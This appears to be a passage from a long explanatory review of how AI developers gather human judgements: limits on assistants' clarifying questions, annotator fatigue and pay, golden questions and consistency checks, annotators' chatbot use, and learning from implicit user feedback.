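Limiting the number of questions doesn't make them better, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the model checks each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. With the same limits, review reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions but only 5% of the most worthwhile ones. Review without the record was less selective and, for the same demand on attention, earned less reward than a limit alone.

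In shopping, the review sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated the options on a product page as the user's preferences. For example, a list of waist sizes in stock doesn't show which size the shopper wears. Even without question limits, assistants obtained only 31% of the requirements that the simulated shoppers were holding back. Missing questions, which a limit can't fix, were a bigger problem in shopping than unnecessary ones.

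### What people found tiring

Zhang and colleagues tested the attention cost by having two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. Without seeing the calculated costs, the annotators chose which conversation in each pair seemed more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions.

In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of optional questions. Annotators judged the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of answers (95% confidence interval about 65% to 85%), excluding those that reported no difference. In the other 60 pairs, they judged the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of answers, so the number of questions alone was a weak guide to how tiring a conversation seemed.

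For pairs with equal counts, the score for the questions' worth correctly predicted 73.6% of the annotators' choices, almost as many as the full formula. Reading effort alone predicted 57.3%, and the number of words in the questions predicted 56.7%, not clearly better than guessing. Pointless questions therefore seemed to matter more than long ones, which fits the reactions to the Philadelphia interviews.

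However, the test was poorly suited to detecting an effect of length, because the researchers had chosen pairs of similar length. The typical difference in reading effort was 0.10 units, compared with 0.70 for value. The result is therefore only weak evidence that long questions aren't tiring, though it is good evidence that pointless ones are.

The annotators were also told to consider how frequent, readable and justified the questions were when judging which were more burdensome. The formula is made up of the same three factors, so its agreement with the annotators may partly show that they followed instructions. The instructions for judging overall tiredness mentioned none of these factors, which makes the 75% result more convincing.

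### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues also tested a value-of-information rule adapted from Dong and colleagues. Compared with allowing unlimited questions, the rule raised attention cost by 4% and lowered reward by 2 points. Telling assistants to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by 16%, less than half the reduction from the loosest hard limit.

The adapted rule was easy to get past. It allowed a question if its expected benefit exceeded a threshold of about 0.27, and in a sample from three models, 82% of the best candidate questions exceeded it. The rule did not apply to confirmations and suggestions. In the three customer-service domains, a question that the rule still rejected after two revisions went to the user anyway.

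In a follow-up with three OpenAI models, the researchers closed these loopholes and raised the threshold. The average number of optional questions fell from 3.4 to 1.7 at one threshold and to 0.4 at a higher one. A strict version can therefore reduce questions, but hard limits still scored 3 to 4 points higher for the same amount of attention.

Another follow-up combined the original threshold with a hard limit. The assistants asked about as many questions as with the limit alone, but they scored 4.5 points lower and the judge rated their questions less worthwhile. The loopholes therefore can't fully explain the threshold's poor results, because it also led the assistants to ask worse questions.

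One likely reason is that the adapted rule left out utility. It measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation of the user's request. Like information gain, this measure ignores how much the answer would improve the outcome.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Their assistant, which does estimate the improvement in task reward, planned household tasks for simulated users. It satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The researchers didn't compare their assistant with a hard limit, so their result doesn't show which approach is better.

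The model may also have estimated the benefit of questions poorly. Its estimates did not correlate with the judge's scores among the questions the adapted rule approved. Dong and colleagues' tasks came with a list of possible animals, diseases or flights. A customer-service request has no such list, so the model has to generate the possible interpretations before it can compare them.

*CLEAT* (2026) points to another possible reason. The classical value of information assumes that the assistant makes the best possible decision after it gets an answer, but an assistant might ask which size a customer wants and still order the wrong one. The question then bothered the customer for nothing, even though a better assistant could have used the answer.

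The two studies also measured success differently. Dong and colleagues compared scores after deducting points for questions, and their rule didn't always lead to fewer questions than the alternatives. With GPT-4.1, it led to an average of 11.8 questions per animal, compared with 8.5 for the 90% confidence threshold.

The second study is therefore strong evidence against one adaptation of the value-of-information rule, but only weak evidence against the principle behind the rule. A hard limit is the safer way to control how often an assistant asks questions, because it works even if the model's estimates are wrong.

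### Simulated users and chosen costs

Simulated users don't get annoyed, ignore questions or switch to another product, so neither study can show whether frequent questions reduce the number of answers users give. The annotators in the human test only read conversations between AI systems, so they could judge whether a conversation seemed tiring but weren't interrupted themselves.

The results also depend on how much the simulated users volunteer. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues gave the users the customer-service benchmarks' original instructions. Without limits, the demand on users' attention fell by 47% for Astra and 24% for GPT-4.1. Limits still reduced it, but the review step became less reliable. With a limit of one question, the review step lowered Astra's reward by 2.5 points, after raising it by 11.7 points in the earlier test. It is unclear which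 kind of user is more realistic.

The researchers chose, rather than estimated, a maximum of 1 unit for each of the two surcharges in the attention cost before they collected any human judgements. This choice hardly affects the main result. If every optional message counts as 1, the savings are 70%, 49% and 33%. A bigger problem is that a tenth question counts the same as an identical first one in both studies, whereas the burden builds up in the bother-cost formulas. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed cost is a simplification.

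Both studies also treat every question as a burden, though people may like some questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 online participants use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half first answered two preference questions that the researchers had screened for relevance. These participants were more satisfied with the assistant's answers than those who got no questions.

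They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including some that broke a stated requirement. Neither formula accounts for this drawback. These participants also wrote fewer follow-up requests, which could affect training because a developer who learns from users' corrections would have fewer of them.

Requests for training feedback would score poorly under both formulas. A user doesn't need to rate an answer to finish a task, so Zhang and colleagues' judge would probably give the request a value near 0, and even a perfectly readable request would carry a penalty of about 2 units. The request would also have zero value of information for the current task. A developer could still use a question budget for feedback but shouldn't simply copy the limits of one to three questions, because those came from tasks in which answering helped the user get a better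 result.

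## Paid and professional annotators

Paid annotators have agreed to answer questions, and their wage compensates them for the annoyance, so a limit of one to three questions makes little sense for them. They can still refuse by turning down a contract or quitting, so a developer who wants more answers has to think about pay and turnover rather than response rates.

Pay doesn't keep annotators alert. Their accuracy may fall the longer they work, although experiments on long surveys suggest this more clearly than studies of annotation do. If it does fall, the developer pays the same wage for worse labels.

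### What a tired label costs

When both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and an annotator's mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the information gain from each label is 1 − H(accuracy) bits, where H is binary entropy.

The table assumes a wage of $30 an hour and one label a minute. The drop in accuracy is invented.

| | Accuracy | Information per label | Cost per label | Cost per bit |
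|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested annotator | 85% | 0.390 bits | $0.50 | $1.28 |
| Tired annotator | 75% | 0.189 bits | $0.50 | $2.65 |

Accuracy falls by only 10 points, but information from the tired annotator costs about twice as much.

At these rates, even a long paid break could be worthwhile. A tired annotator provides 11.3 bits in an hour. If a 10-minute break fully restored their accuracy, they would provide 19.5 bits in the remaining 50 minutes. Any break shorter than about 31 minutes would increase the total for the hour, but only if it restored their accuracy as fully.

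The same calculation can justify very high wages for experts. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the pay that platforms advertised in late 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised $300 an hour and the worst-paying one $24. If a specialist judged legal answers with 95% accuracy and a generalist managed 60%, each of the specialist's labels would carry nearly 25 times as much information. If both worked at the same pace, the specialist would cost less per bit even at 12.5 times the generalist's wage.

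### How developers buy judgements

According to Lambert, a developer buying preference data from a data company first agrees with the company on detailed instructions, including how to handle unusual cases. The company then delivers judgements in weekly batches, typically for about six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks to correct misunderstandings and hopes to see the data improving its model by week four or five.

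Expert annotators are scarce, so developers have to book work on mathematics or programming weeks ahead and can't easily postpone it if their model isn't ready. An inexperienced team may spend the last weeks of a contract collecting judgements on outputs from a model it has little confidence in.

A developer that has already booked annotators' hours saves little by stopping early, so it has a reason to fill them with the best questions left, even if those are poor. A system that questions its users can instead stop as soon as no remaining question is useful enough to justify annoying them.

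### Time limits and lost work

Journalists have reported that some annotators get too little time. The Guardian interviewed ten people who train Google's AI, and casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the report at length. About six months after one rater started at the contractor GlobalLogic, her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes, she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

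At 240 words a minute, reading two such responses takes just over four minutes, so the fifteen-minute limit cuts the time left for checking facts from about 26 minutes to 11. A rater under pressure can save time most easily by checking less, and no one can tell from the finished rating. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, sometimes had only three minutes per answer.

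Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that Google told the Guardian that raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, rushed ratings would distort Google's measurements rather than its training data. An article in The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 contract AI workers. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

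A survey suggests that the problem extends beyond Google. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union survey may attract people with complaints, so these percentages may not hold for all annotators.

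Many of the same workers also had too little to do. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. The median worker reported $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. A worker with that wage and those hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer.

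Workload and waiting for tasks can lead annotators to quit. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who trained a model for a leading AI lab. The client cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers on the project. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her final two weeks she found only three hours of work in total. She left after a little over two months.

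In other cases, the company ended the work. Bianet also interviewed a man who had spent two years on a project when his 30-person team learned by email that it was over. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports that the outsourcing firm Sama laid off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. Outlook Business's *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports an allegation that GlobalLogic gradually replaced experienced raters, some of whom had earned $28–32 an hour, with contractors paid $18–22.

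Some companies present irregular work as a benefit. Contractors on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described inconsistent earnings and projects that could disappear without notice. Scale AI responded, in Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*, that the work is flexible and contributors choose when and how to take part.

None of these reports gives a turnover rate or measures how turnover affects labels. They do show that many people who lose this work wanted to keep it, so an annotator's departure doesn't always mean they refused to continue.

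### Breaks and better interfaces

Two papers on crowd work tested short interruptions to monotonous tasks. *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) proposed "micro-breaks" and reported a preliminary study of them. The follow-up, *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015), found that brief, entertaining diversions between tasks made workers more likely to keep going, while the quality of their work stayed about the same.

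That is useful evidence about boredom and dropout, but it doesn't show that breaks restore accuracy. Crowd workers can rest whenever they like, so scheduled breaks may do little for them. Such breaks might help more in an office with fixed shifts.

Developers could also make each comparison easier. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tried this in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, with six in-house annotators at Google who had spent at least six months evaluating summaries. With the old interface, they picked the best of five summaries. The new one had more readable text and let them highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. The annotators judged summaries of 500 documents with each interface.

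Agreement fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had also made the task harder by asking annotators to choose and rank several of the best summaries instead of picking one. The annotators were also new to the tool, and agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The study therefore can't show whether highlighting helped. The rise does suggest that replacing experienced annotators lowers agreement at first, since new people have to learn the tools.

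All six annotators said the highlighting feature was useful, yet one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please the company that employs them. Annotators might play down their tiredness for the same reason, so developers should be cautious about relying on what they say about a shift.

### Hidden test questions

To catch careless work, companies often mix in "golden questions", which have known answers. These are easy to write when annotators label pictures of cats and dogs, but many comparisons of chatbot answers have no correct choice. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a golden question should have an answer nearly everyone would agree on and look like the ordinary questions. Annotators who can recognise the golden questions can answer only those carefully.

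The researchers use an existing reward model to find such questions. It gives each pair a probability that people prefer A, which they convert into a certainty score:

certainty = 2 × |P(people prefer A) − 1/2|

A pair with a probability of 99% scores 0.98, and one with 55% scores 0.10. The company uses the highest-scoring pairs as tests, ideally after experts have checked them. In most of the six preference datasets the researchers examined, the reward model matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the highest-scoring 10% of pairs.

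They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were tests. For half the participants, the tests were real golden questions. The other half got the same test pairs with an added instruction, such as to select the first response. Everyone knew they would receive a bonus worth half their base pay only if they passed.

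| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

These accuracies cover the seven other comparisons, so the gaps are about 0.8 and 0.5 of a question. The real golden questions separated good annotators from poor ones somewhat better in this small sample. Every participant had both the tests and the bonus, so the result doesn't show that either made anyone more careful. Nine comparisons are also too few to tire most people.

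Passing two tests is weak evidence about any one person. The next table compares three pass rules for people who are 95% accurate when they pay attention.

| To pass, a person must get | Always attentive | Clicks randomly on 30% of items | Always clicks randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 right | 90% pass | 66% pass | 25% pass |
| All 5 right | 77% pass | 36% pass | 3% pass |
| At least 16 of 20 right | 99.7% pass | 69% pass | 0.6% pass |

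Twenty test questions, allowing some mistakes, work well for catching an annotator who never reads the answers, but much less well for catching one who stops reading for the last third of a shift. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions.

### Checking annotators against themselves

Companies can also have an expert check a sample of each annotator's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is inefficient for preferences. As in *Users as Annotators*, η stands for attentiveness, here the share of items a person judges carefully instead of at random. When most comparisons are close calls, even careful people often disagree with the expert, so agreement is a weak measure of effort.

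Their alternative is to show annotators some items twice and check whether they give the same answer:

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0, they always repeat their answer, and if it is 1, they repeat it only half the time.

Suppose a company wants to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time. Suppose also that in every comparison, 70% of careful people, including experts, prefer A, and that δ is 0.1.

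| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Items needed for 5% error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an expert | 58% | 56.4% | Over 10,000 |
| Repeat the question | 95% | 86% | About 110 |

The paper's own calculations are more favorable to experts, because they assume the expert can use the exact share of people who prefer each answer. Even so, on three of four real datasets the company would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per annotator. If each annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the experts might as well do much of the labelling themselves. On the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, the company would have to inspect far fewer items.

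Repeating questions reveals only random choices. Someone who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice both times and look careful, and so would someone who remembers their first choice. The evidence for the method comes from theory and existing datasets, so it still needs to be tested on working annotators.

It also treats an annotator's attention as constant. With the numbers above, measuring fatigue by comparing early and late hours would take about 110 repeated items in each period, which is a lot of extra work for someone who may already be tired.

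### Tying pay to measured quality

The two papers by Liu and colleagues use the same economic model to analyse bonuses. The company announces how pay will depend on measured quality, and the annotator then decides how hard to work, which the company can't observe directly. The company wants useful labels at a low wage, while the annotator wants higher pay for less effort.

A simple contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose score on test questions passes a threshold. Adding more questions makes the score more accurate, which should help the company, but it also lets annotators safely reduce their effort until they are only just above the threshold. To keep effort high, the company has to adjust the threshold or the bonus, and some annotators who make the intended effort will still miss the bonus through bad luck.

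The main theorems describe how quickly the company's result approaches the ideal one, in which it could see everyone's effort. With n test questions, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to these quantities:

- **Fixed bonus for passing:** 1 / √(n × log n)
- **Pay that rises steadily with the score:** 1 / n

If these rates held exactly, going from 25 to 100 test questions would cut the shortfall by about 58% with a fixed bonus and by 75% with steadily rising pay. According to the golden-question paper, the fixed bonus still has an advantage, because a threshold gives the company clearer control over the effort people choose.

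These proofs assume that annotators weigh pay against effort and choose the level of effort that is best for themselves. Real annotators may not know how a bonus works, or may care about doing the job well. Hata and colleagues found that a lenient accuracy rule did not make the image annotators they studied careless, although under this model it should have. The proofs also concern motivation, and a bonus can't restore the concentration of someone who is already trying hard but has been working for seven hours.

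How a company pays for time may matter as much as the bonus. The Google annotators in the interface study received the same daily rate however many summaries they judged, so they gained nothing by rushing. Victoria lost her pay for any task that ran over the time limit, which gave her a strong reason to submit an answer before she had finished checking it.

### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

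Instead of trying to keep everyone alert, a developer could send each question to whoever is most alert at the time. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's dissertation at the University of Coimbra, proposes a system that does this. It uses three kinds of information about each annotator:

- **Past accuracy**, both overall and for each type of label.
- **Mood**, on a scale from 1 to 10.
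- **Fatigue**, based on how many items the person has recently labelled that day. The first level starts at 50 items, and every 20 more add another.

The system estimates how difficult each item is and which labels are plausible. It then predicts how accurately each annotator would label the item at that moment, and assigns it to the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

Mortágua tested the system on five standard datasets with simulated teams of 30 annotators. Each point of mood changed an annotator's accuracy by 6%, and each level of fatigue lowered it by 2% in one version of the simulation and 4% in another. The full system produced more correct labels than choosing annotators by past accuracy alone, by 37% in the first version and 42% in the second. The models trained on those labels improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%.

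The result follows largely from the assumptions, because the simulated annotators got tired according to the same rule that the system used to predict their tiredness. Mortágua found no measurements of how much fatigue affects annotation, so the 2%, the 4% and the threshold of 50 items are guesses.

The comparison also favours the new system because Mortágua didn't test a simple cap on items per person. If a developer always picks the person with the best record, a few people may get most of the work. In the simulation, fatigue depends on at most two periods of the day, which contain 408 items in total. One person who labelled them all would reach fatigue level 18, but nine people could share them without anyone reaching 50 items, so a cap would prevent all fatigue.

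A cap would also avoid most of the privacy problem created by the system, which needs to know each person's mood throughout the day. Mortágua suggests that future versions could also measure pupil size and heart rate. Annotators already work under close surveillance. A Sama worker told Arends that Meta's tracking system recorded even her bathroom breaks. Outlier contractors said software took screenshots while they worked, although a source familiar with the system told Eastern Eye that it was meant to ensure accurate payment.

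Companies can also fail to protect the data they collect. In April 2026, Mercor, a company that supplies expert annotators, faced several lawsuits after a security breach. According to Bianet, the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Records of mood and heart rate would be even more personal. Bianet also cites research by the American Psychological Association in which workers under electronic monitoring were nearly twice as likely to say their job harmed their mental health. That is only a correlation, but measuring workers' moods would be counterproductive if it worsened them.

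Annotators would also have a reason to hide how they feel. If the system pays by the task and gives less work to tired people, anyone who admits to being tired loses money. To avoid this, the developer would have to pay annotators for time spent resting as well.

### Annotators who use chatbots

Tired or hurried annotators can also have a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a chatbot, based on their keystrokes and a program that detects AI-written text. This was a small study of a writing task, done when chatbots were much weaker, so it is poor evidence of how many annotators use them now.

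A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), estimated chatbot use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The chatbot summaries were good but resembled one another.

Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI system that answers online surveys and found that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Passing a check is therefore no longer good evidence that a person read the question, though the study didn't measure how many annotators use AI to answer for them.

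The newer monitoring methods may have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues select golden questions that are easy for a reward model, and these would probably be easy for a good chatbot too. A chatbot would probably also give much the same answer when a question is repeated. Offering a bonus for passing the tests might even encourage annotators to use one. Clicking at random takes less effort than pasting two answers into a chatbot, but only the chatbot's choices are likely to pass.

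If annotators used a chatbot to choose their labels, a reward model trained on those labels would learn the chatbot's preferences instead of people's. The developer could get those preferences directly from the chatbot for much less than an annotator's wage.

### Choosing questions for paid annotators

The methods for choosing questions are easier to apply to annotators than to users, because a developer can calculate what each question costs by multiplying the time it takes by the annotator's wage. At $30 an hour, a comparison that takes six minutes costs $3. The developer still has to decide how much it will pay for a bit of information, but it doesn't have to decide how many bits of information would justify interrupting a user. If it has already paid for a fixed number of hours, it can choose the questions that provide the most information per minute.

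That rule can fail if hard questions tire people faster. Suppose easy questions take 2 minutes and provide 0.2 bits each, while hard ones take 6 minutes and provide 0.72 bits, which is more information per minute. Suppose also that an hour of hard questions lowers accuracy enough to halve the information from the next hour, as in the earlier example, while an hour of easy ones has no effect.

| Two-hour session | First hour | Second hour | Total |
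|---|---|---|---|
| Only hard items | 7.2 bits | 3.5 bits | 10.7 bits |
| Only easy items | 6 bits | 6 bits | 12 bits |
| Easy items, then hard ones | 6 bits | 7.2 bits | 13.2 bits |

A system that picks the most informative item each time would choose only hard items and get the worst result. The best order here depends on the invented assumption that easy items aren't tiring. If an hour of dull, easy comparisons lowered accuracy as much as an hour of hard ones, the developer should start with the hard ones, so that people are alert for the items that provide the most information per minute.

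To find out whether hard items make annotators less accurate on later ones, a developer could randomly assign annotators to start with hard or easy items, then give everyone the same golden questions, which have known answers. The developer pays for the time each item takes, but the invoice doesn't show any loss of accuracy on later items.

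## Training signals that need no request to a person

A developer can avoid annoying users and paying annotators by using signals it doesn't have to ask people for. One is implicit feedback, which consists of judgements the developer infers from what people do or say while using a product. The developer can also have an AI model judge outputs, or check them automatically, for example by running code to see if it works. Each of these judgements costs very little, but the developer may misinterpret it.

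### Accepted code suggestions

Programming tools provide some of the clearest implicit feedback. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns these reactions into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

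0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The 0.25 works much like a penalty for the annoyance a question causes, and the designer has to choose it in the same way.

The retrained model interrupted programmers with 21% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a 28% higher share of those it made. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

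Silence is harder to interpret than a key press. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar experiment in which the editor recorded a rejection if the user didn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But the user may have been reading the suggestion or answering the phone. Suppose 30% of programmers want a suggestion, and a quarter of those react too late. The recorded acceptance rate would be 22.5%, so with Cursor's simplified reward the model would learn to withhold a suggestion worth showing.

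### Finding feedback in chat logs

Chatbot users don't press a key to accept an answer, so developers look at the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count praise as positive feedback. They count a message as negative feedback if it rephrases the request, points out an error, corrects an error, or asks for something the answer left out.

Researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. Some came from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free use of ChatGPT models, and the rest came from LMSYS, a site where people compare models. Feedback was very common in both, and almost all of it was negative. However, the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of messages that contained feedback, so they can't show how common feedback is in general.

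Estimates for WildChat alone vary widely. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages into new requests, retries and praise. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts and shares.

| Source | What counts as feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Retries and praise | 45% of follow-up messages |
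| Liu and colleagues | Praise and the four negative kinds | 92% of follow-up messages in 34 conversations |

Part of the gap may be chance, since 34 conversations is a small sample, but it also depends on definitions. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot may be complaining about a poor answer or just taking the next step in their work.

GPT-4o-mini detected feedback poorly when Liu and colleagues had it label every follow-up message in the conversations. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Its yes-or-no labels were right 41.6% of the time, so flagging every message would have been more accurate. The automatic labels in Google's coding-chat study were more accurate than GPT-4o-mini's, and newer models would probably improve on both.

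### From complaints to training data

The simplest approach treats praise as a thumbs-up and a complaint as a thumbs-down. This discards what the user actually said, so Jin and colleagues use the content of the complaint as well:

1. A model finds messages that ask for a better answer.
2. Another model rewrites the earlier answer in light of the message.
3. A reward model scores both versions, and the developer discards rewrites that score lower than the original.
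4. The developer trains on the remaining pairs as if a person had preferred the rewrite.

Most of the improvement came from quality filtering, which included the third step. Filtering raised the gain from training from 2.5 to 23.4 points on tests based on real users' conversations, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. Reward models usually learn from comparisons that someone requested, so the method probably still needs those comparisons but gets more use out of them.

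The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a Llama model before training. The users' complaints were therefore about answers no longer in the data, which may be one reason the unfiltered pairs were so weak.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models to imitate those answers. They also tried new answers to randomly chosen requests. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

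| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with praise and complaints as thumbs | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
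| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the user's complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than training on new answers to random requests. For Vicuna, it was worse than no further training. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from imitating a stronger model, which a developer can do without user feedback.

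### Is the feedback useless, or the judge?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback is useful but AI judges often fail to recognise the improvement it brings. To test this on answers with known errors, they took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions and had another model plant four kinds of error, one at a time, producing 2,000 flawed answers. In one, a database command lost the condition that limited it to inactive accounts, so it would delete every user.

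They also collected 1,000 examples of criticism from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each answer with and without the feedback. The feedback on the planted errors was simulated and explained how to fix them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each new answer fixed the problem. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two new answers without seeing the feedback. The last column covers cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and it counts ties as mistakes.

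| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower fix rates for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, but the benefit of feedback is about as large. The judge's mistakes are surprising because it chose the original o3 answer over the flawed one at least 96.6% of the time, so it could usually detect an error when little else differed between two answers. The rewritten answers differed in many ways, and a larger share of the changes in those written without feedback were to style, which may explain the mistakes.

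The results for real complaints are much less certain. When people checked whether answers had fixed the problem, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.81 for planted errors but 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model given a complaint is also more likely to address it, whether or not the complaint was right.

This study therefore shows that feedback can help a model repair a particular answer, but it doesn't overturn the results of Liu and colleagues. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the repaired answers. They also didn't rescore the earlier study's WildBench answers to check whether the AI judge, which scored both benchmarks, had missed more improvements on WildBench's harder questions.

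Another explanation is that many complaints apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is a better answer for them but not for everyone who asks about pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such feedback, which removed about half of the real examples. The earlier study had no such filter, so its models may have learned to follow wishes that most users don't have.

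### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the search for feedback and the rewriting. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each word in the answer the user had received:

signal for a word = ln(probability given the conversation and the next message / probability given the conversation alone)

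Training makes words with a positive signal more likely and words with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of an extra word from 20% to 2%, the signal is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3, and the model learns to leave the word out. If the user instead asks about something unrelated, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from the message.

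The researchers trained several small models on about 50,000 follow-up messages from 14,000 WildChat conversations. With conversations that a filter had selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test with an AI judge, from 83.9 to 85.0 on an automatic check of whether answers follow instructions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. The last two gains are small, but flaws in an AI judge can't explain them. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank and the score on hard maths and coding tasks fell by 0.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on those tasks even with the selected conversations.

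### AI judges

Reward models are already AI judges trained on human comparisons. A general-purpose chatbot can judge outputs with even less human input by comparing them using a set of principles written by people. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. One set of principles can guide millions of judgements, and the chatbot doesn't get tired or annoyed. Some annotators already use chatbots secretly, so a developer who openly chooses an AI judge at least knows where its labels come from.

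AI judges and people can agree about large improvements. OpenAI's o3 model rated the chatbots that Jin and colleagues trained well above the original model. Ten people who each judged 50 answers also preferred the trained versions, in 73–74% of comparisons. But that is a small group, and an AI judge that agrees with people about which model is better overall may still be wrong about individual answers.

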